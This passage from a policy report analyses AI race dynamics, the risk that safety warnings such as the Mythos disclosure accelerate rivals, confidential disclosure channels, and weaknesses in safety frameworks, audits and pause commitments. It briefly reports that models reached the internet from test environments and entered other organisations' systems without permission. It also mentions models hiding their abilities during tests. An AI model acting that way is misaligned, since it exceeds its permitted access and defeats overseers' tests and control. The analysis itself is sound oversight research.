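| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

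The common rule in the table is the single research share that would maximize the three labs' combined profit, rather than one designed for the public. It would nearly halt capability research for more than five years. If the labs can wait only one extra year, most of the benefit disappears.

Gan also tests a requirement that every lab devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety, with no limit on speed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent. The labs offset some of the benefit by raising capability research from 50 to 75 per cent of their compute. With the same share of compute for safety and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe is 4.1 per cent.

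Competition undoes only part of this measure. A drop of 21 percentage points is still large, and a requirement that achieved it would be effective. The rebound may also be smaller in reality. In the model, the labs spend 25 per cent of their compute on safety research and 75 per cent on capability research, which leaves none for customers. They accept this only because revenue from customers doesn't count in their payoff, whereas real companies need that revenue. In a milder test, Gan makes safety research 25 per cent more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 per cent if the labs kept to their old pace, but they speed up and it ends at 66 per cent.

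*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also includes a 25 per cent minimum. It adds a second minimum of 70 per cent for outside customers, which leaves only 5 per cent for capability research. The customer minimum is what limits speed, so Gan's 53.6 per cent shows what might happen if a government adopted only the safety minimum.

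### What drives Gan's numbers

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. Its racing figures of 18 months, a 75 per cent risk and three companies come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, and chose k to produce that result. The model takes the 75 per cent risk as given and shows how much more slowly the labs would choose to go if they could bind one another, so it can't show that racing is that dangerous.

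The answer depends heavily on how much labs learn about safety by waiting. Gan again borrows an example figure, that strict regulation could bring the risk down to about 40 per cent, and treats it as the effect of a 12-month pause. If labs learned nothing by waiting, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and even a rule applied to all labs would not slow them.

How much a common rule reduces risk also depends on the starting risk. When Gan assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe under racing, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent. That is a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 at the higher starting risk.

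The starting risk also changes which force matters more. When it is 75 per cent, removing the prize closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule if the externality is still there, but only 39 per cent if the externality has already been removed. Because the two forces multiply each other, there is no single correct way to divide the effect between them. The average of the two figures is 65 per cent, and it falls to 44 per cent when the starting risk is 25 per cent. This matters somewhat for policy, since a windfall clause would act on the prize, while liability would, in principle, act on the externality.

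Finally, the model leaves out foreign labs, which a domestic rule would not bind, and the harm that waiting would do to patients who would have benefited from faster medical research. It also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does. And a common rule isn't the only thing that could slow the labs. In Gan's model, publishing every capability finding immediately would also slow them, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the two firms can sometimes hold back without a government making them.

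### Objections to the race models

People may not behave like the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put 338 participants into a simple two-player race. In each round a player could take a safe step, or an unsafe one that went 1.5 times as far and paid more but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Contrary to the preregistered predictions, neither raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent nor participants' general attitude to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe step.

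In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also appeared to make unsafe choices more likely, but the evidence for this is weaker, since the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two versions of the full analysis. These results give some support to the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals. However, one player's risks could not hurt the other in this game, and its choices were very different from a frontier developer's decision about whether to delay a launch.

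Developers may also care about more than winning. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which says the company will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to build safe and beneficial AGI. In Armstrong's terms, this expresses low enmity. The paper is sceptical because the developers are private companies with an incentive to gain market share.

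*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from 2026, develops the objection further. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so an agreement to stop will not hold without enforcement. The essay argues that the AI race is a different game if the chance of doom is high enough. If the other side has paused, building alone is worse than pausing whenever the probability of doom is above W/(W + L), where W is the value of winning and L is the size of the loss from doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. Above the threshold, each side prefers to pause as long as it is sure that the other will, and the hard part is providing that assurance.

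This is a good reason not to treat racing as inevitable. But mutual racing is a stable outcome in that game too. Armstrong's formula divides the lead by enmity, so even mild rivalry is dangerous when two teams are almost level. For example, with a lead of 0.01 and enmity of only 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1.

Another objection is that safer products can attract customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing firms that build products on one provider's AI model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. These mistakes cost an agency money, so a safer chatbot helps it take business from the others. Competition generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may still spend too little, because it doesn't collect the full value of making its model safer.

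Tsoy rightly restricts the result to everyday errors and excludes catastrophic risks. Customers can leave an agency whose chatbot gives bad advice, but they can't switch providers after a catastrophe, and they may have no way to tell beforehand which company is more likely to cause one.

Safety and speed also don't always conflict. The race model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by only half a unit, a follower would have to give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, and the leader's safety in the original example would double from 0.4 to 0.8. Halving the slowdown therefore helps as much as doubling the lead, and it gives a rival no reason to feel threatened.

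Checking an AI's work may sometimes let a company move faster. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that as AI agents become cheap, the scarce resource is people's ability to verify what the agents have done, and that companies good at verification will have an advantage. They don't expect this advantage alone to stop companies from skipping the checks, because a company that deploys unchecked agents keeps the gains while others share the risk.

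How much a rule helps may depend on how dangerous it is to hurry. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which the finish is near and careless developers move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. If carelessness causes a setback more than 78 per cent of the time, developers tend to choose safety without a rule. Below 33 per cent, they all do better on average by hurrying, and a rule would reduce their benefits. Regulation helps only between those figures, where developers hurry even though they would be better off if everyone were careful. These thresholds depend on what developers gain and lose. If the setback were a catastrophe that also killed people outside the race, a rule could be worth having at a probability far below 33 per cent.

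## Can warnings and disclosure speed up rivals?

The race models above fix in advance what each team knows about the others. In practice, a developer can change what rivals know by publishing something, such as a safety warning. Defenders, such as the people who maintain software or run hospitals, can act on the warning. But competitors also read it, and they know that an AI model is rarely dangerous unless it is also very good at something. A rival that concludes it has fallen behind may speed up. This is a signalling effect, because the change in risk comes from what the warning leads others to believe.

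### The Mythos disclosure

The best-known case began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced an unreleased general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Maintainers had already fixed both. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now.

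Anthropic kept the model from the general public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Defenders did benefit. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update on *Project Glasswing*, the project's partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported to them, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

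In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Five months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck (2026) counted 202 fixes among 26,153 findings, or 0.8 per cent. That count understates the benefit, since Mozilla alone fixed more than 202 flaws. But a warning helps only as fast as defenders can act on it, and here they were slow.

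Besides the warning, Anthropic's announcement included benchmark results, the claim that Mythos had the highest scores of any model yet on a range of coding tasks, and the prices participants would pay once the credits ran out. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* noted that the model's hacking skills came from general improvements, not special training. That is useful for competitors to know, because it means they don't need a special method to develop similar skills.

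### What rivals did next

A week later OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer security requests, to vetted defenders. Willison (2026), in a post on *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, called it "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos". Then, on the *Core Memory* podcast of 21 April, Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", a remark reported in Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. (Altman has issued some alarming warnings too. A BBC column recalled that in 2015 he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime.)

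This looks like a reaction, but nobody outside OpenAI can show that it was one. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that the company had been building its cyber defence programme for years, and the access scheme it expanded in April dates from February. Giving defenders a more permissive version of an existing model is also different from speeding up research. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) points out that to show a warning made a rival accelerate, a researcher would have to compare the rival's actions with the schedule it had before the warning. Frontier developers don't usually publish those schedules.

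The evidence from China has the same problem. In June, security researchers said that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could match the latest American models at finding bugs, according to OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*. Another Chinese company, 360 Security Technology, unveiled two tools that it says match Mythos (The Wire, 2026). Either company may have sped up after April. They may also have been doing this work already, since a Chinese firm was claiming results close to Mythos's in scale when Mythos was still new, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*.

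It isn't clear when rivals first learned about the model. One Chinese commentator translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* cited leaked documents that described a new tier of model "larger than Opus", Anthropic's previous top tier. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC, also translated there, worried that Glasswing shut out Chinese companies and left them to develop the technology on their own. If Chinese companies sped up for that reason, the restricted access was a bigger cause than the warning.

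A dispute over a mathematics problem is better evidence that a frontier developer reacts to news of a competitor's progress. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with an Anthropic employee, alleged that information about their work had reached OpenAI before it sent the successful prompt. No safety warning was involved, however, and starting a mathematics project is much easier than bringing forward a training run.

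### When openness calms a race

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams in a race often take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this depends on how much luck there is in the race. Their model also has two sides that give up performance for safety, but the better performer doesn't always win. If the two sides' performance levels are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

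e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a performance lead of 0.2, a side wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1, 77 per cent if m is 6 and 98 per cent if m is 20. Decisiveness is low for a new technology that nobody quite knows how to build, and high for one that improves on something that already works.

The two effects of openness are easiest to see in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.6.

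- If each side knows only its own capability, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.
- If both capabilities are public and the rival's is 0.2, the leader can relax. It chooses safety of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent.
- If both are public and the rival's is 0.55, the leader can afford safety of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent.

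Openness makes this race safer if the lead is larger than 0.2 and more dangerous if the lead is smaller.

Averaged over all possible gaps between the two sides, whether openness is safer than secrecy depends on decisiveness (m), or how much a small lead, rather than luck, determines the winner. In one case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity of 0.9, openness is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Two sides that know they are nearly level will cut corners if a tiny edge settles the race. If luck matters more, cutting corners gains them little and could still cause a disaster, so they have much less reason to do it.

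Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the Cold War. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, when it and the United States were close in the space race. The United States gave its delayed programme a higher priority and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted a treaty that bars them from trying to catch up.

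These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. South Africa's neighbours may have had many reasons for not building a bomb. In their plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including theirs.

It is hard to say where frontier AI fits in this model. The leading companies seem close together. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, was drawing attention in June for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work (carrying out tasks independently). New AI models also mostly improve on existing ones, which suggests high decisiveness. If both are true, publishing capabilities would probably make the race more dangerous. But nobody has measured m for AI, and the model compares a world where both sides' capabilities are public with one where both are secret, while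 a warning usually reveals something about only one side.

### Why a true warning can provoke a rival

Ding, an economist at Renmin University of China, models that one-sided case. Laboratory A has tested an AI model and found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. It can publish a warning or stay silent, but it can't fake the evidence. The warning contains no benchmark scores, so its rival, laboratory B, has to infer how advanced A is from A's decision to warn.

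The numbers in this example are invented. Among laboratories with a dangerous finding, a share q = 0.6 are at an advanced stage. Warning brings A a benefit b, but checking the evidence and removing sensitive details lowers its payoff by anything from 0 to C = 5. If B speeds up, A loses K_H = 2 if it is advanced and K_L = 1 if it isn't, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose.

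Suppose B loses 4 by speeding up, counting the extra risk now that the danger is confirmed, and gains 10 from catching up if A is advanced and nothing if it isn't. B will then speed up only if it thinks the chance that A is advanced is at least u = 0.4.

Take b = 1.4.

1. If B never sped up after a warning, advanced and less advanced laboratories would warn equally often. B would put the chance that A is advanced at 60 per cent, which is above its threshold, so it would want to speed up.
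2. If B always sped up, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by warning and gain at most 1.4, so it would keep quiet. Any warning would have to come from a less advanced laboratory, and B would have no reason to speed up.
3. The stable outcome is in between. B speeds up after some share x of warnings, and x settles where B's belief is exactly 40 per cent and it doesn't mind either way.

An advanced laboratory warns with probability (b − 2x)/5 and a less advanced one with probability (b − x)/5. B's belief is therefore 40 per cent when

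0.6(b − 2x) / [0.6(b − 2x) + 0.4(b − x)] = 0.4

which gives x = b/2.8. (In general the divisor is K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u), and x can't go above 1.) At b = 1, a warning makes B speed up 36 per cent of the time. At b = 1.4, it does so 50 per cent of the time.

B's belief about A is the same in both cases. A larger benefit persuades more advanced laboratories to warn, which would make warnings a stronger sign of progress. But B responds by speeding up more often, which deters just enough of those laboratories from warning to cancel the effect. An official who checked the published warnings would find more of them, all true, from the same mix of laboratories as before, and could easily miss that the race had become faster. If rivals differ in how much they lose by speeding up, Ding finds that the belief rises a little, but so does the acceleration.

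Advanced laboratories also warn less often than others. At b = 1.4, 8 per cent of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding publish it, compared with 18 per cent of less advanced ones with the same evidence. At b = 1 or below, there is a second possible outcome in which nobody warns, because every laboratory expects a rival to take advantage of a warning. Ding argues that this silence is unlikely to last, since less advanced laboratories have the most to gain from warning.

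A warning doesn't always make a rival speed up. If the danger is only a weak sign of progress, so that q is no higher than u, B keeps to its planned pace. The same is true if A is too far ahead to catch, which matches what Emery-Xu and colleagues found for rivals that know they are far apart.

### Paying for warnings

Whether this raises the total risk depends on how much the warning helps. In Ding's numerical illustration, defenders who receive a warning cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, while a rival that speeds up adds 4. An accident would hurt both laboratories, so giving a warning is worth 0.75 to A even without an outside reward. Any benefit to A above 0.75 must come from elsewhere, such as a government subsidy or good publicity. Combining these figures with the example above gives the following results.

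| Benefit of warning | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Warnings that make the rival speed up | Change in accident risk per dangerous finding (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no reward) | 4.3% | 9.6% | 27% | −0.124 |
| 1 | 5.7% | 12.9% | 36% | −0.135 |
| 1.4 | 8.0% | 18.0% | 50% | −0.120 |
| 2.5 | 14.3% | 32.1% | 89% | +0.122 |

A small reward helps because it prompts laboratories to share some warnings they would otherwise withhold. The best total benefit here is 1.05. Above that, the extra acceleration adds more risk than the extra warnings remove. Once the benefit passes 2.1, the rival speeds up after more than three-quarters of warnings, and the world would be safer if nobody could warn at all.

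Warnings without a reward always lower the risk in this model. A laboratory that warns has to pay for the checking and may lose some of its lead. If all it gets in return is a lower chance of an accident, it will warn only when the defenders' work reduces that chance more than a faster rival raises it. Everyone faces the same accident, so whatever lowers the risk for the laboratory also lowers it for the rest of the world.

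This result depends on A judging the risks correctly, and on the rival's haste not endangering people A ignores. It also no longer holds if A benefits from warning in some other way. Anthropic got other benefits from the Mythos announcement, which Schneier called "a fantastic PR move". One Chinese commentator quoted by ChinaTalk compared Glasswing to collecting protection money. These benefits don't show that the announcement raised the risk, but they mean the model's reassuring result doesn't apply to it.

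Critics and defenders of the companies often argue about whether such warnings are sincere. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that talk of extinction can advertise how powerful the technology is. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no ties to the industry are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. Alexander's evidence is good, but it doesn't show how rivals will react. In Ding's model, some warnings speed up the race even though all of them are true.

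### Confidential channels

Private disclosure can warn defenders without alerting competitors. *Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities*, a 2024 report by O'Brien and colleagues, proposed institutions for this, and Ding's model can be used to estimate roughly how much they might help.

Suppose that, at b = 1.4, laboratories can also report through a confidential channel. It earns the same outside reward as a public warning but reaches fewer defenders, so it cuts the accident risk by 2 points instead of 3. A now loses only 0.25 in benefit by reporting confidentially. If B sped up after half of all public warnings, as it did before, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially, and B would be speeding up in response to laboratories with no lead. B therefore speeds up after only 12.5 per cent of public warnings. About half of the advanced laboratories that report still do so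 publicly, and B's belief after a public warning stays at 40 per cent.

With the reporting channel, many more laboratories report something, and the share among advanced laboratories rises from 8 to 23 per cent. Each dangerous finding reduces accident risk by about 0.57 percentage points, up from 0.12. The channel also makes public warnings safer, because rivals have less reason to try to catch up with the laboratories that issue them.

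However, rivals must not find out about the confidential reports, and the Navier–Stokes episode suggests that rumours can travel quickly. Glasswing would not count as a confidential channel because, although it kept the details of unfixed flaws private, it announced to everyone that the model existed and what it could do. One of its launch partners, Google, is itself a frontier developer. A confidential channel would probably have to run through a government body or a trusted third party, and it would need a way to reach small software projects without telling the whole industry.

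Secrecy also makes claims harder to check. Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it about Glasswing, and a fully private system would require even more trust. Ding suggests that an oversight body could keep confidential logs of all test results and compare them with what laboratories choose to publish. Mandatory reporting could supply those logs, but if the rule made every dangerous finding public, the rival in the example above would speed up every time.

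### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that it is risky for developers and governments to describe AI as a race, even if no race is under way, because doing so may make conflict more likely and encourage people to cut corners on safety. They suggested presenting AI as something for countries to develop together.

In the race models, such talk could do harm by raising enmity, which makes the leader less safe, or by raising the apparent value of catching up. In the example above, catching up with an advanced laboratory was worth 10 to the rival. If a speech about AI as a decisive weapon persuades the rival that it is worth 16, the rival would speed up if it saw at least a 25 per cent chance that A is advanced. At b = 1.4, it would then speed up after 61 per cent of warnings, up from 50 per cent.

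The Soviet missile boasts of the 1950s are a striking historical example. Premier Nikita Khrushchev claimed Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the United States would believe it was far behind and give way. Instead, the Americans built missiles as fast as they could. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the boast might have worked if Khrushchev had backed it up with proof. However, it is hard to separate the effect of his boasts from that of US Air Force estimates, which also put the Soviet Union far ahead.

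Mistaken beliefs about a rival also mattered in the race for the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein urged the US government to take the possibility of a bomb seriously, but he later said he would have done nothing to support the bomb if he had known that Germany would not succeed in building one.

Similar language is common in AI. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Anthropic wrote in its Mythos announcement that the new cyber capabilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A Chinese official who read that would have learned that a dangerous capability exists, that an American company has it, and that the company wants China to stay behind. After 360's launch, OODA Loop, a technology and security publication, argued that offensive capability would increasingly define national power and that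 once one country demonstrates something new, competitors inevitably follow.

It is much less certain how far such talk changes anyone's plans. Governments have plenty of other reasons to invest in AI, and people talk about a race partly because they are already in one. Anthropic said in a later essay that Chinese laboratories were not far behind on model intelligence and were held back by a shortage of compute. If that is right, a frightening speech in Washington might make Chinese leaders want to go faster, but they would still lack the chips to do it. The stronger argument against race rhetoric is that it does little for safety, so even a small chance of provoking a rival is not worth taking.

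### The case against silence

Warnings are different because defenders need them. Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos before long, and it said in May that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the first public sign of the problem might have been a wave of attacks. Willison wrote on launch day that restricting the model to security researchers "sounds necessary to me". ChinaTalk quoted an anonymous Chinese security researcher who also thought it made sense to let large companies test their own systems first.

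Warnings can also prompt governments to act. The Trump administration had been reluctant to regulate frontier models, partly to stay competitive with China, and acted only after Anthropic's warning, according to the news report *'It's a hurricane warning'*. The president then signed an order encouraging companies to submit powerful new models for voluntary government review before release. Voters and legislators can't respond to dangers they haven't heard of, and they wouldn't hear of them through a confidential channel between companies and security teams.

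A company that stays silent may also fail to keep its model secret, as the leaked Mythos documents show. Rivals would then learn about the model while most defenders went without help. Hidden progress can also make it harder for companies to judge whether a competitor is really holding back, a problem that Fudenberg and Koh discuss in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

How much harm a warning does depends largely on how soon rivals would have caught up without it. If Zhipu was going to release a strong bug-finding model in June whatever Anthropic said in April, the disclosure gave defenders two months to prepare and did very little harm. If the disclosure brought such a model forward by a year, it did much more harm. The published evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these cases, though two months is a short time to plan and train a new model from scratch.

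A developer can also warn people without including everything that Anthropic did. Software maintainers need to know which flaws to fix and how urgently, but they don't need a chart showing how far the model is ahead of its predecessor or a statement about which country should lead. Without these, a rival could still guess that the developer has made progress, but it would have less evidence.

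## Do voluntary commitments and audits reduce risk?

An audit lets outsiders learn about a dangerous model without alerting the developer's rivals. Experts rate audits highly, and many companies have promised to test their models and act on the results. But an audit helps only if the company acts on a bad result, and most companies have kept the option of not doing so.

### From a test to a decision

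Most of these promises are in safety frameworks, the policies that companies publish on how they will handle catastrophic risks. Twelve companies published one after a summit on AI in Seoul in 2024. Under the standard that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* applies to them, a good framework would work roughly like this (the figures are invented):

1. The company states how much risk it will accept, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people.
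2. It chooses a measurable warning sign. For example, it might treat a model as dangerous once it can guide novices through half the steps of making a pathogen.
3. It decides in advance which safeguards a model past that threshold needs and how well they must work. Filters might have to stop 99.9 per cent of attempts by hired attackers.
4. It tests the model and the safeguards, and keeps testing after release because attackers find new methods.
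5. If the model is past the threshold and the safeguards fall short, the company stops developing or deploying it until they work.

An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests properly and whether the safeguards perform as claimed. The company may also write a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the risk is below the stated level. The company can argue that the model isn't capable of the harm, that the safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. A model that hides its abilities during tests would undermine the first argument.

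A failure at any step weakens the whole process. Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous. The audit covers the danger 70 per cent of the time, its tests then find it 80 per cent of the time, and the company responds properly to 60 per cent of what they find. The process stops about a third of the dangerous models, so the share of new models that are dangerous and get through falls from 10 per cent to 6.6 per cent. Perfect tests would cut that share only to 5.8 per cent, while a company that always responded properly would cut it to 4.4 per cent.

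A developer often controls the most important steps of its own audit. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest, but she also knows how audits go wrong. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, imagines a developer that hires a firm to evaluate its safety controls and agrees a narrow scope with it. The firm tests what it agreed to test and writes a favourable report. Nobody has lied, but the largest risks may have been outside the scope, and the firm may also have helped to design the controls it tested. If the auditor finds a serious problem, the developer can dispute it or press for a narrower scope, and an auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to give way.

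A company can also change the risk threshold it set. When a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, rewriting the policy is much easier than building new safeguards or delaying the launch. Stating the acceptable risk as a number lets outsiders see the change but doesn't prevent it.

### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, published scores for all 12 frameworks. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave quotations and reasons for each score. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

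The researchers also calculated the score a company would get by matching the best of the 12 on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who checks, what the board sees) | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Governance scores ranged from 7 to 49 per cent, and governance has the widest gap between the median and the combined best practices. This gap is also the hardest to excuse, because a company can appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit team without a scientific breakthrough. Low scores for risk analysis partly reflect immature science, since nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance that a new model will escape human control.

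None of the 12 companies scored as high as 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero for plans to look for dangers nobody has thought of yet. For loss of control, companies tended to describe open research questions instead of the safeguards the criteria required.

These scores rate documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings, and no framework score would have revealed that behavior. The standard is also partly SaferAI's own, since the criteria come from earlier work led by one of the researchers, Siméon Campos.

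Nobody has shown that companies with higher scores have fewer accidents, and the comparison would be difficult. Anthropic, which scored highest, has reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). This could mean that the highest-scoring of the 12 frameworks didn't prevent serious failures, or that a company with better monitoring finds and admits to more of them.

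### Promises to stop

The promise to pause is the most demanding one in any framework, and most companies have kept it vague. They write that they "may consider" a pause or will pause "as appropriate", and often don't make clear who would decide.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. In February 2026, the third version of the policy replaced this with a weaker commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the strictest safeguards are now in the second group. Anthropic would still consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a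 list of safety goals.

The company gave competition as a main reason. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It also said that governments had been slow to act, and that the science of testing was less clear-cut than it had hoped, which often made it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

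Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, warned that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. A more basic objection is that the original promise was valuable because it would hold under commercial pressure. Anthropic was already known to have competitors when it made the promise in 2023. If their progress is a good enough reason to drop it, the promise was never going to bind the company under commercial pressure.

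The race models don't clearly support Anthropic's reasoning, though it is close to their logic. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals partly slow down too, and the industry gets some, but much less than all, of the benefit of a common rule. A pause by one company would then be weak but not counterproductive. Gan adds that rivals' responses depend on how the prize is structured, so this result could change under other assumptions. A lone pause would raise risk only if the companies that took the lead were considerably more dangerous than the one that stopped. Anthropic's higher framework score is limited evidence that they would be, and the company has an obvious interest in believing it.

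OpenAI had already made its own promises depend on what competitors did. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

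SaferAI found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. For example, three companies might each commit not to release a model that adds more than 1 percentage point to the risk from models already available. If the first company's model adds 1 point, that model becomes part of the baseline for the second company. If the second and third companies' models then add 1 point each, the risk rises by 3 points in total without any company breaking its commitment.

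The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. When a company doesn't publish a record of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. Anthropic did better here than it might have, because it announced and explained its change.

Its chief executive recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which developers would compete on safety. By September he had concluded that investing in safety was not enough, and that developers also needed to improve their models more slowly.

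### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Cohere, G42 and Microsoft, which all have safety frameworks, did not sign.

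The text fits on one page, and webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls, which monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company must also ensure that its models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
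- An internal team with the power to check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that governments might eventually have good reason to turn the four layers into binding rules.

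The second and fourth layers address gaps. Most of the companies SaferAI assessed had no internal auditing in their frameworks, so a company that fully implemented the accord could raise its governance score considerably. But the accord sets no level of acceptable risk and doesn't specify any finding that would require a company to hold back a model. It covers the fourth of the five steps above in some detail and leaves the first and last to each company. It also has no penalties, and Trump told reporters it was "morally binding".

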